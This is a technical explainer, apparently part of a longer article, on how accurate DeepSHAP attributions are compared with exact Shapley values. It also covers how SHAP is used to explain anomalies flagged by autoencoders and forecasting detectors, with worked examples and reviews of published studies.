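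Suppose three genes have attributions of 3, 2 and 1, and the second belongs to two groups, one with the first gene and one with the third. The groups' totals are 5 and 3, which add up to 8 instead of 6, so the rule multiplies both by 6/8 to get 3.75 and 2.25. Chen and colleagues applied the rule to models that predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast tumours from gene activity. Several of the gene sets with large attributions matched processes that other researchers had linked to these diseases.

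Rescaling can reverse the sign of a group's total when attributions have different signs. For example, if gene A gets +5 and gene B gets −4, a group containing both genes has a total of +1, and a group containing only B has a total of −4. The group totals add up to −3, but the two genes' attributions add up to +1. Rescaling the group totals to match means multiplying them by −1/3, which gives the group containing only B +1.33, even though B lowered the output. When groups overlap, it is safer to report the unscaled sums, even though they don't add up to the model's output.

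## How accurate is DeepSHAP, and which networks does it suit?

Researchers have tested DeepSHAP in several ways. The most direct test compares its attributions with exact Shapley values. An ablation test masks features in order of their attributions and measures how much the model's output changes. A stability test repeats the calculation with different background sets and measures how much the attributions vary. A method can do well on the ablation and stability tests even if its attributions are far from the Shapley values.

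### Why more computation doesn't remove the error

Sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP make random errors, which shrink as they try more subsets. DeepSHAP always returns the same answer for a given network, input and baseline, so any error is a bias that running it again doesn't reduce. In their survey, Chen and colleagues attribute this bias to the chain rule and to the approximate rules for nonlinear functions.

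The bias appears when features interact inside a nonlinear function. The error was small in the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but it can be much larger for other inputs. At (101, 100), with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 51 and −50, while the Rescale rule gives 101 and −100.

If the unit had an offset of 100, so that y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 100), then 101 and −100 would be exactly right, because the sum inside the ReLU would never fall below zero for any mixture of input and baseline features. In general, DeepSHAP is exact for a ReLU network if each ReLU stays on or stays off across all such mixtures, because the network is then linear over them. DeepSHAP never runs the network on the mixtures, so it can't detect whether this condition holds.

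Local accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because 101 − 100 and 51 − 50 both equal 1. For an image of 784 pixels, local accuracy is one equation in 784 unknowns, so attributions whose errors cancel out still satisfy it.

The error also depends on how a network is built. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) give the same output. At (3, 1), again with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. Rescale gives these values for the first version but 2 and −1 for the second. Implementation invariance requires networks with identical outputs to get identical attributions, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) lists it among the properties that DeepLIFT lacks.

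### Tests against exact values

Chen and colleagues (2019) compared the propagation rules on a single unit with four inputs, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100). They tested 100 random inputs, with each feature between −1,000 and 1,000, against a baseline of zeros. RevealCancel, the rule that separates positive from negative contributions, came much closer to the exact values than Rescale. A variant that divides the contributions at a different threshold did slightly better than RevealCancel.

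The table below shows the size of the errors for one such input, (300, 200, −400, −500). The output falls from 100 on the baseline to 0 on this input, so every row adds up to −100.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 125 | 91.7 | −141.7 | −175 | – |
| RevealCancel | 150 | 100 | −155.6 | −194.4 | 16.7 |
| Rescale | 75 | 50 | −100 | −125 | 45.8 |

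Rescale makes every attribution too small here, but it made both too large in the earlier example, so a user can't correct the bias by scaling the attributions down.

Ancona and colleagues tested whole networks when they introduced a rival method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). A Shapley value is an average over coalition sizes, so for each size k, DASP estimates how much a feature adds, on average, to a random set of k other features. To avoid trying the sets one by one, it calculates the mean and variance of each sum in the first layer over all sets of that size, treats the sum as normally distributed, and passes the means and variances through the remaining layers.

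Suppose four other features contribute 3, −1, 1 and 1 to a hidden unit. The six possible pairs sum to 2, 4, 4, 0, 0 and 2, and DASP's formulas correctly give the mean of these sums as 2 and the variance as 2.67. The error arises at the ReLU, where DASP treats the sums as normally distributed. None of the six sums is negative, so the true average after the ReLU is still 2. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance includes some negative values, which the ReLU raises to zero, so DASP's estimate is 2.09. DASP also treats the units within a layer as independent, although they share inputs.

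The researchers compared the methods on three networks, using a baseline of zeros throughout:

- A fully connected network rated the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. They computed exact Shapley values for 100 test cases, which took 262,144 runs of the network each.
- A convolutional network looked for patterns in DNA sequences of 200 letters. For 50 sequences, they ran a sampling method about 800,000 times each and treated the result as the truth.
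- A second convolutional network classified handwritten digits of 784 pixels. Sampling the true values for 50 images took about four hours.

Ancona and colleagues didn't test DeepSHAP under its own name, because with a single baseline of zeros it is the same as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, which they included. They measured both the size of each method's errors and how well it ranked the features. On all three networks, DASP came closer to the true Shapley values than DeepLIFT, integrated gradients or removing one feature at a time. On the DNA data, the best of the methods that work backwards through the network used RevealCancel in the dense layer and Rescale elsewhere. These results are the best evidence that DeepSHAP's bias matters in trained networks, although they don't show whether averaging over many baselines would reduce it.

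DASP's accuracy requires more computation. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of features, unless the user tries only some of the coalition sizes. DASP also needs a formula for how each type of layer changes a mean and a variance, and the original paper covers only weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling. Another alternative, Shapley Explanation Networks, restricts the network itself, typically to units with two to four inputs, which makes it possible to calculate each unit's Shapley values exactly. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, DeepLIFT is more biased than either but supports more kinds of layer.

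More recently, Bödeker and colleagues used DeepSHAP on networks that correct errors in quantum computers. To check its accuracy, they trained a small network with 12 binary inputs and calculated both exact and DeepSHAP values for 14,000 data points. The correlations between the inputs' attributions formed similar patterns under both methods. DeepSHAP seemed to assign more credit to combinations that signal "hook errors", in which a fault in a measurement spreads to several of the qubits holding the data. The researchers concluded that these differences didn't change their interpretation.

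This supports the paper's use of DeepSHAP to find patterns, but it is little evidence that individual attributions are accurate, because doubling every attribution would leave all the correlations unchanged. The exact calculation replaced absent bits with their average value, so if DeepSHAP averaged over the 1,000 background samples in the usual way, the two methods estimated slightly different quantities. The test also used a plain feed-forward network, whereas the networks that the paper mainly explains are recurrent and multiply activations together.

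It is now practical to test DeepSHAP feature by feature on larger networks, because VeriSHAP can compute the exact Shapley values for comparison. On the 22-feature Mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues computed these values in 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 199 seconds for one with residual connections, which let a layer's input skip that layer. For networks with smooth activation functions, the computation took 70 seconds with Swish and 670 seconds with tanh.

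### Ablation and speed

Researchers have mostly tested DeepSHAP by ablation, which doesn't require exact Shapley values. If the attributions are good, masking the features with the largest positive attributions should lower the output quickly, and masking those with the most negative ones should raise it.

In the largest of these tests, Chen and colleagues explained a model that recognised handwritten zeros by feeding a convolutional network's output into a collection of decision trees. They used 100 random background images and masked the top 10% of the pixels. DeepSHAP did better than Kernel SHAP and LIME, and about as well as IME, a method that samples orders separately for each feature. It was also about ten times faster, though the other methods each used 100,000 samples.

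In a test on home equity loan data that masked five of the 22 features, DeepSHAP was about as good as the best alternatives and several orders of magnitude faster than Kernel SHAP and IME. When explaining a model's loss instead of its prediction, DeepSHAP was about 100 times faster than the alternatives.

An earlier test, from 2019, used simulated data with 60 features in groups of three almost identical features. Chen and colleagues masked all the features, then restored them one at a time, starting with those that had the largest attributions. DeepSHAP did slightly better than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples and IME with 4,000. The researchers suspected that sampling noise partly explained the other methods' results.

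Sampling noise is one possible reason DeepSHAP could beat methods that converge to the exact Shapley values. In the digit test, the researchers suggest that Kernel SHAP's attributions may sometimes have looked different because its default settings simplify its explanations. Another reason is that ablation can favour the wrong attributions. For example, the model 4x₁ + 6·min(x₂, x₃) outputs 10 at the input (1, 1, 2), and its Shapley values against a baseline of zeros are 4, 3 and 3. If a network computes the minimum with a ReLU, Rescale gives 4, 6 and 0, because it assigns all the credit for a minimum to the smaller number.

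Masking x₁, the top feature by Shapley value, lowers the output from 10 to 6. Masking x₂, the top feature by Rescale attribution, lowers it to 4. Rescale therefore scores better on the ablation test, although two of its three attributions are wrong. The test also depends only on the features' order, so it wouldn't distinguish attributions of 101 and −100 from 51 and −50.

Chen and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with Kernel SHAP only on models that ended in trees or a loss function, so their comparisons mainly test the extension of DeepSHAP to chains of models. For networks alone, they cite a study by Schwab and Karlen in which DeepSHAP was fast and did well in ablation tests on images. They also cite Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, who found that many methods that work backwards through a network produce attributions that hardly depend on its later layers, but that DeepLIFT does not have this serious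 fault.

Chen and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP for debugging and for finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with stronger guarantees until it converges, or using a model that people can interpret directly. The ablation results fit that advice, since they show that DeepSHAP is good at finding influential features quickly but don't show that its attribution values are accurate.

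### How much the background set matters

DeepSHAP is deterministic for a given background set, but users normally draw that set at random. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured how much this affects the results. They trained a small network on 21 measurements from intensive care patients to predict death in hospital, then explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they repeated the calculation with 100 different random sets.

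The variance of the attributions for age, summed over all admissions, fell from 153 with 100 baselines to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. The other measurements followed the same pattern, roughly as expected for an average of random draws.

These variances are suspiciously large. If the output is a probability, as the paper describes, every exact Shapley value for a single baseline lies between −1 and 1. The variance of an average over 100 independent baselines would then be at most 0.01 per admission, or about 135 in total. Age, systolic blood pressure (271) and platelet count (325) all exceed this limit. Either the figures are on a different scale from the one described, or many attributions lie outside the range possible for exact values.

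Rescale can produce attributions larger than any possible change in the output. For example, suppose a network outputs the probability sigmoid(x₁ − x₂), the input is (101, 100) and the baseline is all zeros. The exact Shapley values are 0.62 and −0.38, but Rescale gives 23.3 and −23.1. A probability can't change by more than 1, so users can spot this sign of error without knowing the exact values. Adding more baselines would make such attributions more stable, but not necessarily more accurate.

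Yuan and colleagues also ranked the 21 measurements by the total size of their attributions and divided each ranking into quarters. They compared every pair of rankings using two scores, both of which equal 1 for identical rankings. The Jaccard index measures whether a quarter contains the same measurements in both rankings, and an adapted version of BLEU, a machine translation score, measures whether neighbouring measurements appear in the same order.

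| Baselines | Same members (Jaccard) | Same order (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

A user can therefore trust roughly which measurements rank near the top, but can't rely much on whether one ranks fourth or fifth. The top and bottom quarters were generally more stable than the middle ones, and the researchers took this as evidence that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, because a measurement can move up or down out of a middle quarter but can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction.

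The make-up of the background set matters as well as its size. About 9% of the patients in this dataset died, so a random set of 100 contains about nine deaths, give or take three. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) proposes balancing the classes in the background data. Balancing changes the base value, so the attributions explain a different comparison rather than explaining the same one more accurately.

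The test in which an all-black baseline hid the importance of black pixels was another case of this. It used a network that correctly classified 75.56% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Chen and colleagues explained its predictions for photographs of a black plane, horse and ostrich. They found the same bias with IME and integrated gradients, so the problem was the baseline and not DeepSHAP's rules.

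Retraining the network can also change the attributions. *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026) ranks quantum measurements by their importance to a network and averages DeepSHAP values over repeated samples to reduce noise. The attributions still differed between networks trained from different random starting points. Larger background sets don't remove that variation, because each network may have learned to use its inputs differently.

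### Integrated gradients and expected gradients

The closest alternative to DeepSHAP is integrated gradients, which averages the network's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It computes Aumann–Shapley values, an extension of Shapley values to games with infinitely many tiny players. It changes all the features from their baseline values to their input values gradually and together, instead of one after another. Ancona and colleagues question how well this suits models with a limited number of features, each of which may have a large effect. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over a background set, just as DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT.

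With the same baselines, all these methods give the exact Shapley values for a linear model. Integrated gradients also gives them for the product of two features, because moving both steadily from baseline to input has the same effect as averaging over the two orders. The methods can disagree once nonlinear functions are stacked. For ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1), moving from a baseline of zeros to (2, 1) raises the output from 0 to 1, but changing either feature alone leaves it at 0. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, as are Rescale's attributions. Integrated gradients gives 0.67 and 0.33, because x₁ changes twice as fast as x₂ along the line from baseline to input.

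Integrated gradients is therefore not a more accurate version of DeepSHAP, though it does satisfy implementation invariance.

### Software limits

DeepExplainer, the SHAP library's version of DeepSHAP, works with TensorFlow and PyTorch models according to its documentation, which doesn't list the supported layers. Users therefore depend on a check of local accuracy, which runs unless they set `check_additivity=False`.

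A failed check usually deserves attention. In the earlier example, the product of two numbers rises from 1 to 15 as the first goes from 1 to 3 and the second from 1 to 5. If the software had no rule for products and used the ordinary slopes at the input, it would give the first number 5 × 2 = 10 and the second 3 × 4 = 12, for a total of 22 instead of the actual increase of 14. Switching off the check would hide this discrepancy without correcting it. Rounding errors can also cause small mismatches, so the size of the gap matters.

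Software that supports multiplying two numbers has to treat the product differently depending on whether one or both of them depend on the network's input. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *ONNXExplainer*, describe a version of DeepSHAP for ONNX, a format for moving networks between software systems. Their program treats the product as linear if only one number depends on the input, and uses RevealCancel if both do. It has rules for more than 25 operations, but the researchers leave some others, such as loops, for future work, as well as recurrent networks that read a sequence in both directions.

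Memory also limits how many baselines DeepSHAP can use at once. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 or 1,000, but Zhao and colleagues found that, for images of 224 × 224 pixels, the library's TensorFlow version could handle only 34 to 81 on a V100 graphics card, depending on the network. SHAP runs the explained image through the network again for every baseline. Running it once and storing the results raised the limit to between 60 and 157 and made the explanations faster. Users can also split the baselines into equal batches and average the attributions, which gives the same result.

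### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, rely heavily on products of activations. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers update each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The network computes both the weights and the information from the tokens, so each attention layer multiplies activations by each other.

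Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the value it multiplies rises from 2 to 10. Their product rises from 1 to 9. Averaging over the two orders in which they could change gives 2.4 to the weight and 5.6 to the value, a total of 8. A program that treated the weight as fixed at 0.9 would give 7.2 to the value and leave 0.8 unexplained. The weights are even harder to attribute because a softmax function makes them add up to 1, so each depends on the scores of all the tokens. A library could assign a rule to every step and make the attributions add up to the correct total, but they would still contain the errors of many chained approximations.

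The sampling methods avoid this problem because they only need to run the model. They require a single number to explain, such as the probability of a particular next word, and a way to leave tokens out. In their survey, Chen and colleagues suggest removing the words if the model accepts inputs of different lengths, or replacing them with a special token marking the gap. Both choices can affect the explanation. For example, deleting the word "not" can produce a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

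The number of tokens is the other obstacle. A 200-word text has 2²⁰⁰ subsets of words, but if it consists of eight sentences, it has only 256 subsets of sentences. The SHAP library's PartitionExplainer uses such groupings to estimate Owen values, a relative of Shapley values in which the members of a group join one after another, with no outsiders in between. The result depends on how the user groups the words. For explaining a model's outputs on many texts, Chen and colleagues suggest FastSHAP, which trains a second network to produce the attributions.

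Computing exact values remains infeasible for networks the size of a language model, since Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on far smaller ones. To check an approximation on a transformer, a user would have to group a short text into perhaps ten phrases and run the model on all 1,024 combinations. That would give exact Shapley values for the phrases, which the user could compare with the phrase totals from any faster method.

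## How does SHAP explain an anomaly flagged by an autoencoder?

An autoencoder returns a reconstructed value for every feature, while SHAP explains one number at a time. Anyone who wants to explain an anomaly therefore has to decide which number to explain. Researchers have used three:

- the reconstructed value of one feature, usually one that the autoencoder reconstructed badly
- the total reconstruction error, which is the anomaly score itself
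- the output of a second model, called a surrogate, trained to predict the total error from the input

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Two sensors normally give the same reading, and an autoencoder reconstructs both as their average. If they read 3 and 1, it returns 2 and 2. Each reconstruction is off by 1, so the total squared error is 2. The surrogate is a crude decision tree that predicts an error of 1.2 if the first sensor reads above 2, and zero otherwise. With a baseline of zeros, which the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, the Shapley values are:

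| Number to explain | Baseline | Input | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed value of sensor 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total reconstruction error | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Surrogate's prediction of the error | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

The first row explains why the autoencoder returned 2 for sensor 1: both readings raised the average. The second row explains why the error is 2. Sensor 2 gets a negative value there because, when sensor 1 reads 3, a sensor 2 reading of 1 produces a smaller error than a reading of 0. The third row leaves 0.8 of the real error unexplained. It also gives sensor 2 a value of zero because the tree doesn't use that sensor, although the autoencoder does.

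The choice of explanation method also depends on what the analyst can access. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, sort these methods by the access they need to the detector and its training data. Kernel SHAP needs a background set and a detector it can run, and DeepSHAP also needs the network's weights. A surrogate needs only a record of past inputs and their anomaly scores.

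### Adding an error layer

An ordinary autoencoder doesn't output its total error, but a programmer can make it do so after training. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, describe adding a layer in which each unit computes the reconstruction error of one feature, followed by a single unit that sums them:

$$L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

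Here x′ᵢ is the reconstructed value of feature i. The extended network takes an input and returns one number, so Kernel SHAP can explain it like any other model.

DeepSHAP can also pass attributions back through the new layer. Write dᵢ for the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and dᵢ⁰ for the same difference on the baseline. The subtraction is a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1, and the Rescale rule gives the squaring step the multiplier

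$$\frac{d_i^2-(d_i^0)^2}{d_i-d_i^0}=d_i+d_i^0$$

In the sensor example, the differences are 1 and −1 on the input and zero on the baseline, so the two squares have multipliers of 1 and −1. Raising sensor 1 by one unit raises the first difference by ½ and lowers the second by ½. Sensor 1's multiplier for the total error is therefore 1 × ½ + (−1) × (−½) = 1, and its attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. Sensor 2 has a multiplier of −1 and an attribution of −1. Both attributions match the exact Shapley values.

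The match holds for any linear autoencoder with squared errors, because the features then interact only in pairs and the Rescale rule splits each pair's joint effect equally. If the autoencoder has nonlinear layers, the rule's usual errors return.

The error layer must receive the autoencoder's input as well as its reconstruction. When DeepSHAP explains a classifier's loss, the true label stays fixed while the features change. An autoencoder's input serves as its own label, so replacing a feature changes both the network's input and the target for its output. If a program replaced values only at the network's input and kept comparing the output with the original 3 and 1, the baseline's error would be 10 instead of 0. The two sensors would then get −6 and −2. These values would explain why the autoencoder reconstructs (3, 1) better from the real readings than from zeros, which is a legitimate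 question but a different one from why the input looks unusual.

Roshan and Zafar (2021), in *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model*, used SHAP to explain an autoencoder's total reconstruction error on records of network traffic. The base value was 0.025. One attack had an error of 0.73, so its SHAP values added up to about 0.7, while those of a normal record with an error of 0.01 added up to −0.015. They then trained a new autoencoder on 30 features with large attributions, and it detected attacks better than one trained on all the features or one trained on 39 features selected by their correlations. This suggests that the attributions are useful for choosing features, but it doesn't test the explanation of any single attack.

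Antwarg and colleagues tried the error layer with Kernel SHAP and found that the features with the highest SHAP values usually also had the highest reconstruction errors. They took this as encouragement to use SHAP, but in most cases sorting the errors would have given much the same list with a single run of the autoencoder. They then developed a method that explains each large error separately.

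### Explaining the worst-reconstructed features

The method works as follows:

1. Run the autoencoder on the anomaly and sort the features by reconstruction error.
2. Keep the features at the top of the list that together make up a chosen share of the total error. Antwarg and colleagues settled on 80% by trial and error.
3. For each of these features, run Kernel SHAP with the feature's reconstructed value as the output to explain. They used a background set of 200 records, chosen without any selection criteria.
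4. Use the signs of the SHAP values to divide the other features into two groups. *Contributing* features push the reconstruction away from the true value, and *offsetting* features push it towards the true value.
5. Show the strongest features in a table, with contributing features in red and offsetting ones in blue.

The meaning of the sign in step 4 depends on the direction of the error. If the true value is higher than the reconstructed one, a feature with a negative SHAP value contributes to the anomaly because it widens the gap. If the true value is lower, a feature with a positive SHAP value widens the gap.

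Antwarg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary database of drug prescriptions, each with ten features. A 30-year-old man with no other illnesses received a large amount of painkillers after a car accident. The autoencoder reconstructs three features badly: the drug amount, the days between prescription and purchase, and the doctor's name. The scaled amount is 1, but the autoencoder returns 0.01.

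The patient's age, lack of illnesses and prescription five days earlier lower the reconstructed amount, so they contribute to the anomaly. The car accident raises the reconstructed amount and offsets the anomaly. From a list of reconstruction errors, an investigator would learn only that the amount was unexpected. The SHAP values also show that it was unexpected for a healthy young man with a recent prescription, and that the accident may justify it.

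The explanation can still leave out much of the error, because SHAP values measure differences from the base value, not from the true value. Suppose the base value, which is the average reconstructed amount over the background set, is 0.30. The recent prescription gets −0.20, his age −0.12, his lack of illnesses −0.07 and the accident +0.10, and everything else gets zero. These add up to −0.29, which takes the reconstruction from 0.30 to 0.01. The true amount is 1.00, so the error is 0.99. The SHAP values don't account for the remaining 0.70, which is the gap between the average reconstructed amount and the true one.

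When the method explains the reconstructed drug amount, it also leaves out the original drug amount, although the autoencoder receives it as an input. If the original amount affects its own reconstruction, as in most autoencoders, the listed values don't add up to the full change from the base value either.

### Antwarg and colleagues' tests

The first test used 15,000 warranty claims from a large car manufacturer, with 1,000 features each. The autoencoder flagged 114 claims, and experts at the company used their existing system and the coloured tables to decide which ones to investigate. Antwarg and colleagues then interviewed four of the experts, who said the tables showed them where to start and helped more with complicated claims than with common ones. For more than 85% of the claims, the top one to three features in the explanation were enough to show what was unusual.

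This is good evidence that people who do this job liked the explanations. It can't show that the tables led to better or faster decisions, because no group of experts reviewed the claims without them. The autoencoder found some anomalies that the company's existing rules had missed, but the explanations played no part in finding them.

The second test used artificial data for which the researchers knew the right answer. Four features were random numbers, the fifth was the sum of the first two, and the sixth was the sum of the third and fourth. They created 5,000 anomalies by replacing the fifth or sixth feature with a random number. They set the weights of several autoencoders by hand so that each reconstructed normal records perfectly. For example, one computed the fifth feature as the sum of the first two, and another computed the first as the fifth minus the second.

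If the fifth feature was wrong, the correct explanation across these autoencoders consisted of the first, second and fifth features. The method gave the correct explanation for all but seven of the 5,000 anomalies. In those seven, one feature was missing, and it appeared when the researchers enlarged the background set.

A SHAP explanation can omit a feature that the autoencoder uses. For example, suppose a linear autoencoder reconstructs the fifth feature as x₁ + x₂. The SHAP value of x₁ is then x₁ minus its background average, which is close to zero when x₁ is close to that average. This may have happened in the seven cases.

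The test was also fairly easy. The unrelated features had weights of zero, so any method that could detect which inputs affect an output should have done well. The test also doesn't show whether the method can identify which feature was wrong, because the first, second and fifth features form one equation and the expected set would be the same whichever of them was wrong.

A harder follow-up used 22 yes-or-no features. One was true only if two others were both true, and another was true if either of two others was true. This time the autoencoder learned its own weights, and the method gave the expected features for every anomaly.

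The third test checked whether the explanations used meaningless features. The researchers replaced one feature's values with random noise, trained an autoencoder on the altered data and explained the anomalies with Kernel SHAP and again with LIME. They scored each explanation by the noise feature's rank, giving 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on, so lower scores were better. They ran the test on a dataset of credit card payments and on KDD, a dataset of simulated attacks on a computer network.

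SHAP scored significantly lower than LIME in every setting. The comparison is fair because both methods explained the same anomalies with the same background set. The scores are harder to interpret on their own. The other features cannot predict random noise, so the autoencoder may reconstruct the noise feature badly, which would put it on the list before SHAP or LIME ran. A trained network may also make some use of a noise feature, and a correct explanation would then have to include it.

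### Did changing the selected features make the anomalies less anomalous?

In the last test, Antwarg and colleagues took 400 anomalies from each of the two datasets. They replaced the values of the worst-reconstructed feature and the features that explained it with either the dataset's averages or the autoencoder's reconstructions. If the explanation was right, the anomaly score should fall. For comparison, they repeated the test with features chosen by LIME and with features chosen at random. The table shows the average anomaly scores.

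| Features changed | Credit card, averages | Credit card, reconstructions | KDD, averages | KDD, reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 0.0252 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Worst-reconstructed feature only | 0.0197 | 0.0197 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| Chosen by SHAP | 0.0173 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Chosen by LIME | 0.0189 | 0.0187 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| Chosen at random | 0.0181 | 0.0182 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |

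Antwarg and colleagues conclude that changing the features chosen by SHAP significantly reduced the anomaly score on both datasets, with either kind of replacement, and did so more than changing those chosen by LIME or at random. In the table, the scores for SHAP are lower than those for LIME and random choice in every column, but SHAP didn't always reduce the original score. When averages replaced the features in the KDD data, the score rose from 0.0005 to 0.0006, so the attacks didn't look more normal, although the score rose less than with LIME or random choice.

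Replacing a feature's value with its average can raise a record's anomaly score because the average ignores the links between features. If the autoencoder has learned that two features move together, replacing only one of them may give the record a higher score.

The advantage on the credit card data is also small. With averages, SHAP cut the score by 31% and random choice cut it by 28%, so SHAP's reduction was only about a tenth larger. LIME did worse than random choice. The statistical tests may show that the difference between SHAP and random choice is real, but this result alone gives a user little reason to run SHAP.

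### Choosing a background for each anomaly

Antwarg and colleagues left the choice of background set for later work. Two studies from 2025 address it by using a background that resembles the situation in which the anomaly occurred.

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, studied the electricity use of a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office building. Their detectors are forecasting networks, not autoencoders. Each network predicts the next hour's consumption from ten features over the previous 48 hours, and the system flags the hour if the prediction is too far from actual consumption. SHAP explains the prediction, and the signs of the SHAP values separate contributing from offsetting features as before.

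For each anomaly, the background set consisted of the 100 most similar 48-hour periods in the training data, with similarity weighted towards the features that mattered most in a random forest. In one example, the network predicted a consumption of 1.60 when the actual figure was 4.75. The most important features were past consumption and the weather when this background set was used, but dates and times, such as the month, when the background set was random.

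The new background sets reduced attribution variability by about 38% on average across the five buildings and five explanation methods. For Kernel SHAP, the reduction ranged from 32% for the shop, where it wasn't statistically significant, to 70% for the factory. The researchers interpret this as making the explanations more stable and reliable.

The study measured how much the attributions varied from one anomaly to another, but different anomalies may have different causes. Using a background similar to the anomaly also makes attributions smaller almost automatically. If all 100 background periods come from the same month as the anomaly, the month gets an attribution of zero. A background made up of copies of the anomaly would give every feature an attribution of zero, which would eliminate the variability but explain nothing. The study therefore shows that the choice of background greatly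 changes the explanation, but not that the new explanations are more accurate.

Another limit of explaining a forecast is that the actual consumption of 4.75 has no effect on the SHAP values, because it is not an input to the network. If the building had used exactly 1.60, there would have been no anomaly, but the attributions would have been the same.

In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) checked their explanations against known causes. They used signals from a research reactor at Purdue University and simulated an attacker who hides an emergency shutdown by replaying old readings. The attack repeated 20 seconds of normal operation five times, so some instruments showed steady power while the reactor was shutting down. Across six versions of the attack, the number of replayed signals rose from one to six.

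The autoencoder reconstructs nine signals in ten-second windows. When a window's reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, a version of SHAP designed for time series explains that error. Vasili and colleagues replaced absent values with each signal's expected course during a shutdown, moving this baseline forward as the event progressed. The method usually uses the overall average, but power should not suddenly return to its average during a shutdown. With the shutdown baseline, a positive attribution means that the signal's departure from its expected course raised the error.

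The method identified the right number of replayed signals in all six versions and correctly marked between 95% and 99% of each one's length. The mistakes came at the start and end of the attack. In the first ten seconds or so, the replayed readings hadn't yet moved far from the expected ones. For about ten seconds after the attack, the signals still looked false because each ten-second window contained some replayed readings.

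This is much stronger evidence than a drop in variability, although all six versions used the same kind of attack and each added one signal to the previous version. The result also depends heavily on the baseline, because any signal that follows its expected course exactly gets an attribution of zero. Subtracting the expected course from each signal might have exposed the replayed ones without SHAP, and the tests don't show how much SHAP improves on that. The method also requires knowing how the signals should behave, which is realistic for a planned shutdown sequence but not for most of the anomalies that people use autoencoders to find.

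### Faster explanations for radio-network traffic

Kernel SHAP can be too slow for mobile networks, which may need explanations within seconds. In *XAInomaly*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) trained an autoencoder on 10,000 records with 20 features to detect phones with unusual traffic or poor service. To explain its anomaly scores, they used a version of FastSHAP that adds two measures of how well the attributions fit the model's output.

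Their version took 22 seconds, compared with 48 for FastSHAP and 320 for Kernel SHAP. Part of the gain came from using a smaller detector. The same method took 34 seconds on the researchers' earlier autoencoder, which had almost four times as many parameters.

The fast method agreed with the slower ones about the most important feature in more than 80% of cases. Basaran and Dressler attribute most of the disagreements to near-ties between features. They also measured how the detector's accuracy changed when they removed the most important features or kept only those. Their method performed best when they kept only the top features, but the reported score for this test, 6.79, falls outside its own confidence interval of 5.53 to 5.96, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

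The study therefore supports the claim that the method is fast and usually picks the same top feature as Kernel SHAP. It offers less evidence about what caused the anomalies, because the dataset's labels show which records are anomalous but not why. The researchers note that weak signals pushed the score up, as a network engineer would expect. This makes the explanations plausible, but a plausible explanation may still not match what the model does. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares six explanation methods for autoencoders that monitor industrial sounds, and measures plausibility separately from faithfulness to the model.

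### Explaining a surrogate

De Bonis, De Cicco and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-driven anomaly flagging in obscured active galactic nucleus light curves with autoencoders*, looked for unusual galaxies whose bright centres are powered by black holes. They trained an autoencoder on thousands of objects, each described by 37 features covering its colours, its shape and how its brightness varied over three years. The autoencoder flagged 38 of 122 galaxies in which dust hides the centre.

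To find out why, they trained a large collection of decision trees to predict the autoencoder's reconstruction error from the same 37 features, then used TreeSHAP to explain the trees. They did this because an unsupervised detector is hard to interpret. But the reconstruction error is also a function of the input, so they could have explained the autoencoder itself by adding a layer that computes the error. The advantage of the trees is that TreeSHAP can quickly compute exact Shapley values for them.

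The explanations helped the astronomers sort the 38 galaxies. Colours were the most influential features for ten of them, and features describing changes in brightness were the most influential for the other 28. The researchers judged that eight of those 28 probably varied in a physically interesting way, six anomalies reflected the limits of a statistical model and 14 resulted from gaps or poor sampling in the observations. For one galaxy, the most influential feature described how well a repeating cycle fitted the data. The supposed cycle lasted 0.09 days, but the telescope had observed the galaxy at most once every three days, so an astronomer can quickly set such a case aside.

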